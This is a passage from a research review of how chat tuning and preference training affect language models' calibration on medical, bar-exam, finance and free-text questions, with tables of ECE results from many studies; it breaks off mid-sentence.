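Zhu and colleagues compared two instruction-tuning data sets, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's requests and responses from 175 human-written tasks, while volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations. Alpaca hurt calibration more, and further passes through the data usually made it worse. They suggest that Alpaca's examples are too alike. After one pass over OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than its base model. They did not test on MedMCQA, and their other two tests were predicting names in Wikipedia articles and predicting the next token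 in general text.

The MedMCQA results partly agree with this, because instruction tuning on machine-written examples raised the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 0.075. The results differ on preference training, but so do the training methods. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with rankings from GPT-4, whereas Tulu's developers used DPO. Zhu and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights in the RLHF stage, a technique known as LoRA. Their instruction-tuning experiments showed that LoRA protects calibration, so it may have prevented harm that full RLHF would have caused.

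He and colleagues found that a similar Llama model kept gaining confidence during reinforcement learning. Its ECE may not have risen, because accuracy can rise along with confidence, but the result makes it risky to generalise from the 2023 finding that RLHF did not harm calibration.

In a later experiment, Xie and colleagues trained the chat-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: supervised tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning cut the average ECE over seven general tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The tasks included trivia, maths and news classification, but no medicine.

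The supervised data here contained correct answers to the kinds of question in the test, much like the letters-only repair. Alpaca teaches a model how to respond to requests, and nothing in it penalises overconfidence in exam answers. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that instruction tuning hurts calibration. The effect of supervised tuning depends heavily on the examples, so "instruction tuning" is too broad a category to call harmful or harmless.

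For current open models on medical questions, DPO seems to harm calibration more than instruction tuning does, though instruction tuning also contributes. The evidence comes mainly from two families of 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Instruction tuning does not have to harm calibration, since Mistral 7B kept its calibration through that stage in the tests described earlier.

### GPT-4o and other large chat models

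Larger chat models were also badly overconfident on MedMCQA. Luo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.198 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 0.205 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.212 for GPT-4o, 0.218 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 0.289 for Gemma-3-27B-Instruct. They give no MedMCQA figures for the base versions, so each number is an upper limit on how much higher the chat model's ECE is than its base version's.

GPT-4o's ECE of 21.23% on MedMCQA is more than twice the error that Bentegeac and colleagues found on MedQA, which was under 10%. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o gets more MedMCQA questions wrong. Its Brier score on MedMCQA was 0.216, almost the same as its ECE. When a model is nearly certain of every answer, both numbers are close to its error rate, so GPT-4o was probably right about 78% of the time. On MedQA it was right 89% of the time, so its confidence could exceed its accuracy by only about half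 as much.

The extra errors on MedMCQA may come from the questions themselves. A one-line recall question gives few clues to a model that doesn't know the fact, while a MedQA question usually describes a patient. Some answer keys may also be out of date, given the age of the exams. Either could cause more errors even if GPT-4o was no more certain on MedMCQA than on MedQA.

GPT-4o's probabilities were still informative. With a temperature fitted to the base model Gemma-3-12B, its ECE fell to 0.070 and its Brier score to 0.148. Assigning a confidence of 0.78 to every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.17.

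## Bar-exam and other legal questions

Researchers have measured calibration much less often in law than in medicine. No published study appears to compare the calibration of a base model and its chat-tuned version on bar-exam questions, or to report the expected calibration error (ECE) of such a pair on MMLU's professional law questions. The closest evidence is accuracy scores, chat models' own confidence ratings, and one comparison of the confidence a model states on professional questions before and after preference training. Probably more than half of those questions are about law.

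### GPT-4's bar-exam score

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, around the 90th percentile of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. OpenAI reports GPT-4's score only for the chat-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether tuning changed the model's accuracy on legal questions. The score also doesn't measure the model's confidence.

Half of the bar-exam score comes from the multiple-choice Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) and the rest from essays and a practical writing task, so the score isn't a percentage of correct answers. The examiners also rescale the MBE, so answering about 60% of the questions correctly can give a scaled score of 133 out of 200. Calibration has to be calculated from the answers to individual questions, which OpenAI did not publish.

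### Rankings and accuracy on the Multistate Bar Examination

Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, tested an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 on an official MBE practice exam. The paper includes a sample question from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam. A man sues a railroad after a train hits his car, and the railroad offers a witness who did not see the accident but will testify that the train always sounds its whistle. Is the testimony admissible? Two options say yes and two say no, each with a different reason. The correct answer is yes, as evidence of a routine practice. A model that puts all its probability on "yes" can still get the question wrong by choosing the wrong reason.

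The best of the seven prompts tested asked the model to rank its top three choices. With the best settings, its first choice was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 68% for the average student. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time.

Based on these figures, a calibrated GPT-3.5 would have given its four choices average probabilities of about 0.50, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.12. Bommarito and Katz did not record the probabilities it gave, so we can't tell whether it was calibrated.

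"GPT Takes the Bar Exam" calls the model's second and third choices very strong, but most of that strength comes from how often the first choice was right. When the first choice was wrong, the second was right about 42% of the time, against 33% for a random pick from the remaining three options. When the first two were wrong, the third was right about 59% of the time, against 50% for a random pick. With only about 200 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

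More recent studies of law exams have also focused on accuracy. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which fine-tunes Llama for the MBE, scores a model by whether it selects the right option. *Thomson* (2026), a study of continued training for large models, does the same with 608 MBE questions. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, uses accuracy for its multiple-choice questions, including when testing GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

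*Thomson* and *LEXam* both have the model reason in writing before it answers, which makes answer-letter confidence harder to interpret. Once a model has written that the testimony is admissible as a routine practice, it will put nearly all its probability on the matching letter, however uncertain it was at the start. A calibration test would need to elicit the letter before any reasoning or measure sampling confidence instead.

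### Chat models' confidence ratings on legal questions

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that in 31.7% of cases, Meta AI reached a wrong legal conclusion and still rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The figure was 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

The percentages are shares of all cases, including those the products rated lower, so the error rate among the highly rated answers must be at least as high. If a rating of 9 means 90%, a calibrated product would be wrong on at most about 10% of the answers it rated 9 or 10. Meta AI and Perplexity exceeded that. ChatGPT may have too, depending on how many of its answers had high ratings. The study describes its measure as an indicator of risk, not a formal estimate of calibration, and it covers finished products but not their base models.

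Two older studies also tested only tuned models. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) included MMLU's professional law questions. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, and every method tested for measuring confidence did poorly on questions that needed professional knowledge. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) tested chat models on questions about US federal court cases. The models gave false answers to more than half of the specific questions, and their confidence did not reliably identify which answers were false.

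This overconfidence may be due more to the difficulty of the questions than to their legal subject matter. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their result is not specific to law, but legal cases are clearly hard for a model that gets a third of them wrong.

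### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared models' stated confidence before and after preference training. They asked models to answer questions from six sets and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. One set, Professional Knowledge, combines four MMLU subjects, which the paper lists as professional accounting, law, medicine and "teaching". MMLU has no professional teaching subject, so the fourth is probably professional psychology. If so, law makes up 1,534 of about 2,700 questions, or 57%.

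The "before" models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the comparison covers only one stage of chat tuning. The "after" models had also gone through either DPO or reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Leng and colleagues tested each model with two prompts, one for a direct answer and one for reasoning before the answer.

The table shows the results on Professional Knowledge before and after preference training. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals a model's average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. That is a reasonable approximation here, since the models' stated confidence was usually high and they got about half the questions wrong.

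| Model and training | Prompt | ECE | Accuracy | Approximate average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | Direct | 0.431 → 0.408 | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | Reasoning | 0.464 → 0.431 | 42.4% → 46.4% | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | Direct | 0.413 → 0.430 | 50.3% → 49.9% | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | Reasoning | 0.486 → 0.478 | 45.5% → 47.6% | 0.94 → 0.95 |
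| Llama 3 8B, DPO | Direct | 0.511 → 0.476 | 41.3% → 49.5% | 0.92 → 0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | Reasoning | 0.509 → 0.429 | 40.7% → 48.3% | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | Direct | 0.413 → 0.432 | 50.3% → 49.1% | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | Reasoning | 0.486 → 0.495 | 45.5% → 46.1% | 0.94 → 0.96 |

Leng and colleagues write that PPO worsened calibration compared with the instruction-tuned models. On the professional questions, however, ECE rose in only one of four PPO comparisons and two of four DPO comparisons. On their arithmetic, science and commonsense questions, ECE rose in six of twelve PPO comparisons.

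The approximate confidence is more consistent with their argument. It rose in seven of the eight comparisons, although usually by only about a percentage point. In several of these, accuracy rose by more than confidence, so ECE fell.

Most of the overconfidence was already there before preference training. The instruction-tuned models stated about 90% confidence but got around half of the answers right. Their confidence ratings were also almost useless for finding errors, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 before preference training and between 0.49 and 0.57 after it, where 0.5 is chance.

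On medical questions, by contrast, DPO clearly raised the Tulu model's ECE when confidence was measured from the probabilities of the answer letters. The two findings are compatible because stated confidence that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise. A study of stated confidence can therefore miss damage that preference training does to the calibration of a model's probabilities.

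### The reward models' bias towards high confidence

Leng and colleagues suggest that preference training encourages high confidence because reward models favour it. To test this, they used RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and checked which version a reward model scored higher.

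When two copies of a response differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently rewarded the copy with the higher score more highly. This held for both preferred and rejected responses. When the researchers gave the rejected response a high confidence score and the preferred response a low one, the reward models ranked the rejected response above the preferred one much more often than before. The bias was weaker, but still present, when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score.

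If a reward model scores "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 3" whether or not the answer is right, reinforcement learning will teach the language model to write high numbers. A reward model can learn this bias because ordinary preference data rarely include explicit confidence scores, so little in its training penalizes a high score on a bad response.

The PPO runs in the table did not test this bias directly, because their training prompts never asked for a confidence score. In another version with the same reward model, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one. Llama's approximate average confidence for direct answers on the professional questions was then 0.996, compared with 0.912 after ordinary PPO. Its ECE was 0.495 instead of 0.408, with almost the same accuracy. Mistral's confidence rose less, from 0.930 to 0.944. The bias can have a large effect when training includes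 confidence scores, but it doesn't explain why the models were so confident before preference training.

One of the proposed repairs changes the reward during PPO. If r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, r̄ a running average of recent rewards and s the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

If a response scores one point above the average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward, while stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. These effects are reversed for a response one point below the average. Stating high confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response is better than average.

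On direct answers to the professional questions, this method lowered ECE from 0.408 to 0.332 for Llama and from 0.430 to 0.369 for Mistral, compared with ordinary PPO. A modified form of DPO did better, lowering Mistral's ECE from 0.432 to 0.257, but the model remained badly overconfident. Both methods work without an answer key, but they train the model to match its confidence to what people prefer, which may differ from what is legally correct.

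### Flawed questions in MMLU's professional law

Some of the measured overconfidence in law may come from flawed questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each MMLU subject. The experts found problems in 18 of the 100 professional law questions, compared with six in professional accounting and one in professional medicine. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions are flawed.

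| Problem | Law | Accounting | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear question or options | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No correct answer | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Based on a sample of 100 questions, the true share of flawed law questions could be from about 12% to 27%. Only two of the 100 had a plainly wrong answer key. The larger problem was questions with more than one correct answer. Gema and colleagues also note that the law questions assume US law without saying so, and that some answers may become outdated.

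### How wrong answer keys affect calibration

A wrong key makes a correct answer count as an error. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and a share e of the keys are wrong. If the wrong keys are spread at random over the three incorrect options, the model's measured accuracy is

(1 − e) × a + e × (1 − a) / 3

The last term covers cases where the model's wrong answer matches the wrong key. The table applies the formula to perfectly calibrated answers with 2% of the keys wrong, as in the law sample, and with 10% wrong, as a more extreme example.

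| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy, 2% of keys wrong | Measured accuracy, 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a calibrated model would look overconfident by about nine points on answers it gives with 95% confidence and by about five points on those it gives with 60% confidence. If 2% of the key were wrong, the larger of these gaps would be about two points.

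The calibration gap changes much less, because the same wrong keys lower the measured accuracy of both models. For example, suppose a calibrated base model is right 60% of the time, and its chat-tuned version is right 66% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. The true gap is 0.20. With 10% of keys wrong, the base model's ECE rises from 0 to about 0.047 and the chat-tuned model's from 0.20 to about 0.255, so the measured gap is about 0.21. The gap grows only because the chat-tuned model has more correct answers that can be marked wrong. Wrong keys could increase the gap more if the base model were underconfident, because they would then offset some of its calibration error.

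Questions with two correct answers can affect the gap more. Suppose a base model gives each correct option a probability of 0.50, but the answer key lists only one of them. The model's top choice matches the key about half the time, so the model looks calibrated. If chat tuning puts 0.97 of the probability on one of the two options, that choice also matches the key about half the time, so the chat-tuned model looks overconfident by 0.47 even though its answer is always legally correct.

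If 11% of law questions were like this, they would add about 0.05 to the measured gap. This is probably near the upper end, since it assumes the two options look equally good to both models and the base model splits its probability evenly between them. Still, a researcher could mistake a difference of this size for evidence that chat tuning harms calibration more in law than in medicine, where flawed questions are rare.

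Gema and colleagues found that several models matched the key at least as often on the flawed law questions as on the others. They suggest that the models may have memorised the questions during pretraining. A question with several correct answers also gives a model a good chance of matching the key without having seen the question. If the models memorised some keys, the formula above overstates the effect of wrong ones.

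Removing the flawed questions would leave only 82 checked law questions, too few to detect a difference of less than about ten percentage points between the effects of tuning in law and in general knowledge. Official MBE questions would probably be better for comparing model pairs. The NCBE tries out 25 experimental questions in each exam and drops some questions from scoring, which should remove many with faulty answer keys or several defensible answers. The 608 questions in *Thomson* would be enough to detect a difference of about four points.

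## Accounting, CFA and other finance questions

Direct evidence is even scarcer in finance than in law. No published study appears to report the expected calibration error (ECE) of both a base model and its chat-tuned version on Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, on accounting exams outside MMLU, or on questions about company accounts. The closest measurements are of chat-tuned models answering questions about company filings and of models solving maths problems. The maths results are relevant because many finance questions require a calculation, and writing out the working changes what a model's confidence means.

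### Recall and calculation questions

Some finance questions test recall, such as "Which inventory method do US accounting rules allow but international standards forbid?" (last-in, first-out). Answering them takes no intermediate steps, so a researcher can measure a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to each answer letter, before it writes out any reasoning.

Other questions need a calculation, such as "What is the price of a three-year bond that repays $1,000, pays a 5% coupon once a year and yields 6%?" The price is the sum of the payments, each discounted at the yield:

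50 / 1.06 + 50 / 1.06² + 1,050 / 1.06³ ≈ $973.27

Swapping the coupon and the yield gives $1,027.23, which would make a tempting wrong option.

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that calculation questions made up 22% of its Level I mock exams and 41% of its Level II mock exams, with none in ethics. Most questions at these levels therefore need no arithmetic, although many still require reasoning about a case.

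### CFA studies without confidence measurements

Patel and colleagues gave nine released models 980 questions and recorded only their scores. GPT-5 scored 94.3% on CFA Level II but 73.5% on the Level III multiple-choice questions, so its confidence could exceed its accuracy by much more on Level III. The best models made almost no errors in quantitative methods and erred most often in ethics, where they missed about 17–21% of the Level II questions, or only four or five out of about 24.

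*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini on 1,560 official mock questions. Its basic prompt asked for the letter first and then a short explanation, so GPT-4o's letter probability would have been a clean measure of confidence. But this study also concentrates on accuracy, and it has no base model. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on Level III and sampled three solutions per question as one way to raise scores. The agreement among those solutions would have been a crude measure of confidence.

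*FinCoT* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison by testing both the base and chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on CFA-style questions, but it reports accuracy, not calibration. A prompt containing expert reasoning plans raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for the base Qwen3-8B and 8 points for the base Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 5 points for the chat-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. A calibration gap measured on these questions could therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

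*ICBCBench* (2026), a set of financial research tasks, asks models to state their confidence from 0% to 100%. It groups the answers into bins of ten and measures calibration as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. With so few answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence in every answer would score about 0.13 by chance, so only large errors are good evidence of miscalibration.

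### Letter confidence after written working

Released models usually write out a calculation before they answer, which improves their accuracy. When Patel and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its CFA Level II score rose from 55.7% to 69.9%. But as with the bar-exam questions, the probability of the answer letter then depends on the working the model has just written, even if that working contains an error such as swapping the coupon and the yield.

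The model's overall probability of reaching an answer is an average over all the workings it might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(working | question) × P(answer | question, working)

The probability a model gives the answer letter at the end of one solution depends on the working it has just written, and leaves out the chance that it would have written different working. Suppose a model sets up the bond calculation correctly in 70% of its attempts and swaps the rates in the other 30%. If it always gives the letter matching its result a probability of 0.99, its confidence will be 0.99 every time, but it will be right only about 70% of the time.

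In *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), Fu, Conde and colleagues measured this effect on MMLU. They asked seven models for the answer letter alone, then for reasoning followed by the letter. The last two columns cover only questions where a model chose the same letter both times.

| Model | ECE, letter only | ECE, after reasoning | Same letter: letter only | Same letter: after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
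| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Over all questions, reasoning raised ECE in five of the seven models. ECE fell in the two GPT-4o models because reasoning also made them more accurate. When reasoning did not change the chosen answer, accuracy could not change, and ECE rose in every model. Confidence increased more on wrong answers than on right ones. The final probability still carried some information. In one example, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave it 94%, compared with over 99% after sound reasoning.

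The answer options can affect a calculation too. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on microeconomics questions in *STEER-ME* and calculated ECE from the option probabilities. They found that calibration tracked accuracy across the models, and they mainly discussed accuracy. On profit-maximization questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often tried each option in the formula instead of deriving the answer. GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it could see the options while reasoning and 27.1% when it saw them only afterwards. A model that is highly confident in a multiple-choice bond price may likewise have only checked the options, which it can't do when an analyst's client asks for the price without providing any.

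### Agreement among worked solutions on FinQA

Confidence can instead be measured by sampling several worked solutions and taking the share that reach the same answer, which accounts for differences in the working. In the bond example, about seven out of ten solutions would give $973.27, so the sampling confidence would be about 0.70 instead of 0.99. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because all ten solutions then give the same wrong price.

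Such repeated mistakes are common in the most direct finance evidence so far, Wang's *Confidently Wrong* (2026). Wang tested three chat-tuned models on about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which require calculating figures such as a percentage change or a ratio from US company filings. Each model worked out one main answer step by step, and Wang measured how many of eight further solutions matched it. To save computation, Wang sampled these further solutions for every wrong answer but only some of the right ones, and reweighted the results accordingly.

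The last column below follows from Wang's figures. A unanimous answer has a confidence of 1, so with ten equal bins, the top bin's contribution to the ECE is exactly the share of answers that are both unanimous and wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Unanimous answers | Wrong among unanimous answers | Lowest possible ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% | 72% | about 20% | 0.14 |
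| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 0.05 |

Llama was the least accurate model, but its sampled answers seldom agreed when they were wrong. Its sampling confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for Qwen. On TAT-QA, a set of shorter questions about tables in annual reports, only 4–7% of all answers were unanimous and wrong.

In 38–53% of the unanimous errors on FinQA, the model had found every number it needed but then used the wrong operation or made an arithmetic error. In another 27–38%, it had missed at least one of the right numbers, for example by reading the wrong year.

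Some of this overconfidence may come from the method. Wang's sampling favoured likely words, which inflates agreement. He also estimates that automatic grading mislabelled 4–6% of answers, about equally in both directions. That could explain much of Llama's 0.05 but little of Qwen's 0.19.

*Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) had models judge whether they were confident in their answers and found a similar problem. On one of its two question sets, also drawn from FinQA and TAT-QA, a stronger model was confident in 89% of its answers, and 75% of those were right. For a weaker model, the figures were 78% and 70%. A yes-or-no judgement isn't a probability, so these figures can't be used to calculate an ECE.

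Wang tested no base models, and base models' good calibration when choosing answer letters may not extend to calculations. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled worked solutions to maths problems from base and chat-tuned models and found both poorly calibrated. The base models were underconfident. The chat-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. This fits their theory, because a model can't easily learn how likely it is to be right before it has worked through the problem.

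### Forecasts of share returns

Forecasting questions differ because often nobody can know the answer. In *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance*, Kumar (2026) asked nine models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters how shares of large US companies would move over the next 1 to 21 trading days. He calls the versions he did not train "base", but they are chat-tuned models with their reasoning mode turned off or set low. Their accuracy was at chance, and their ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.36.

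Kumar then trained the models on past questions with the actual outcomes as labels. Their ECE fell to between 0.026 and 0.044, and they were about as accurate as a simple table of past frequencies. The models had learned little beyond how often shares rise over each period. Those frequencies changed in the 2025 test data, where the 9-billion-parameter model gave an average probability of 0.67 that a share would rise over 21 days, but only 48% did. Calibration on past financial data can therefore fail when the market changes, regardless of the effect of chat tuning.

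### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Maths problems provide better evidence on how further training affects confidence in calculations. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) first tested several models on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and all had an ECE above 0.3. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A solution's score depends only on whether its final answer is right.

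The starting model, labelled "Base" in the paper, is the released Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off, the same chat-tuned model that Wang tested on FinQA. The results therefore show the effect of additional reinforcement learning, not the calibration gap between a base model and its chat-tuned version. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems before and after this training.

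| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

During training, Ma and colleagues tracked confidence on one of the five sets, the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but ECE fell, both on that set and on average, because accuracy rose too. They nevertheless conclude that training worsened calibration, because a measure limited to overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their published definition, that measure can't exceed ECE, so they probably averaged it over only the answers in those bins.

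Their confidence and ECE figures are also inconsistent. On the 2024 AIME problems, training raised accuracy from 27.5% to 42.5%. With an average confidence of 0.98, the trained model's ECE would be at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.370. If the confidence figures are right, average overconfidence fell from about 0.60 to about 0.56 with training. The training clearly raised confidence, but the evidence that it increased overall calibration error is weak. The fall in AUROC is more worrying, because temperature scaling doesn't change the order of simple confidence scores, so it can't restore lost ranking.

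Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the reward, which does not favor keeping any probability on alternative answers. Spreading probability over several correct responses earns the same reward as putting it all on one, so their claim that the best solution always does the latter is too strong. If every response in a GRPO group is wrong, none scores above the average, so the group provides no signal for changing the model. Unanimous errors like those on FinQA could therefore survive this training.

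Ma and colleagues reduced this damage by rewarding the solution and the stated confidence separately. Average ECE fell to 0.128, and accuracy was about the same as after ordinary GRPO.

The maths result would carry over to finance only if reinforcement learning also raised confidence on financial calculations. Its effect on calibration would then depend on whether accuracy rose as much. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) applied GRPO to finance and tested models on 778 questions, including 227 from CFA exams and 114 from FinQA. It measured only accuracy, so its results can't show whether confidence rose more than accuracy did.

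Reasoning could affect recall questions differently from calculations. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning hardly improved accuracy in subjects such as history, and sometimes lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably. A model trained to reason at length could therefore become more certain about a reporting standard without knowing it any better. The effect may be small if the model gives only the letter of its answer. On MedMCQA, which mostly tests recall, reinforcement learning on checkable answers left the Tulu model's ECE almost unchanged.

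## Questions answered in free text

People usually ask a chat model questions without giving it answer options. Such questions make it harder to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and base models follow instructions poorly. Researchers disagree about how much chat tuning worsens calibration on these questions, and most of their evidence comes from trivia and other general knowledge.

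### Wording, grading and instructions

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" The table shows invented probabilities for a model's replies to this question before and after tuning.

| Reply | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Campbell-Bannerman | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Campbell-Bannerman | 0.20 | 0 |
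| Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman | 0.15 | 0 |
| H. H. Asquith | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model's confidence in the right answer, Campbell-Bannerman, is 0.80 in both columns. But the probability of its most likely reply, the product of its token probabilities, rises from 0.45 to 0.80 because tuning makes the model write names in one form. A researcher who used that probability as the model's confidence would see a large rise that reflects only a change in style. Sampling confidence avoids this by grouping replies by meaning.

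Grouping answers by meaning can also make a model look more uncertain than it is. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, describe a model that is certain of its answer but supports it with different facts each time. Few of those replies imply one another, so a strict test of equivalence would put most of them in separate groups. This would happen, for example, to a model that always recommended the same drug but gave varying reasons.

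The choice of grader also affects measured accuracy. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested model pairs on Math-500, a set of maths problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The base Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 percentage points higher than its chat-tuned version with one automatic grader, but only 0.8 points higher with another. If a grader wrongly rejects more of one model's answers, that model will also look more overconfident.

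A base model may ignore an instruction to answer briefly, or may answer and then write another question. For this reason, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF only on multiple-choice exam questions. It thought a fair comparison on free-response questions would be difficult because its method of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

Nakkiran and colleagues reduced this problem by putting five solved examples in every prompt, written in the style they wanted. The chat-tuned models received the examples in chat format, along with instructions about the form of the answer. The prompts for the base and chat-tuned models therefore differed, but both showed what a reply should look like.

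### Llama 2 before and after tuning

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the base Llama 2 70B with its chat version on TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA, and found that calibration was generally worse after tuning. Wang and Holmes put the increase in expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.1 to 0.2 on all three sets.

Tian and colleagues then looked for a better way to measure confidence in chat-tuned models. They first sampled ten short answers, used another language model to decide which were equivalent, and measured the sampling confidence of the most common answer. They compared this with several forms of stated confidence. In one of the most successful, the model gives four guesses in a single reply, with a probability for each, and the researcher keeps the guess with the highest probability.

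The table gives the ECE for ten samples, followed by the ECE for four guesses.

| Chat-tuned model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.231 |

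Stated confidence had the lower error in 14 of the 15 comparisons. When the model gave only one guess and one probability, stated confidence still had the lower error in 12. Tian and colleagues relate the benefit of making several guesses to a psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first.

A lower ECE did not always make the confidence more useful for finding errors. Tian and colleagues also dropped the least confident answers, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged the result over different numbers of dropped answers. For Llama 2 70B Chat, this average fell from 0.865 with ten samples to 0.816 with four guesses on TriviaQA, and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ. Part of the difference could come from accuracy, since asking a model for four guesses may change the answer it chooses.

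Tian and colleagues also had the models express confidence in words, by choosing from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people, which gave GPT-4 an ECE of 0.051 on TriviaQA and 0.148 on SciQ. When they instead set each phrase's probability to the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on other questions from the same dataset, the SciQ figure fell to 0.028. GPT-4's choice of phrase on the science questions was therefore informative, but the probabilities people attached to the phrases didn't match the model's accuracy.

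These results are much better than those for stated confidence on the professional multiple-choice questions. But reward models can encourage a model to habitually state 90% confidence, which will look well calibrated on trivia that the model mostly gets right. Good results on TriviaQA are therefore weak evidence of calibration on harder professional questions.

### Llama 3.1 scored by meaning

Wang and Holmes tested Llama 3.1 70B before and after tuning. They used 1,000 questions from each of several sets, including the three that Tian and colleagues had used (one of these, TruthfulQA, has only 817). They added Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, and CoQA, which asks about a passage of text. They removed trivia questions whose answers had probably changed, such as those about who currently holds an office.

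Their method starts with a score S for how well two answers agree, which another language model assigns. The tested model gives an answer y, and the researchers draw n further answers y₁ to yₙ from it. Its confidence is the average agreement:

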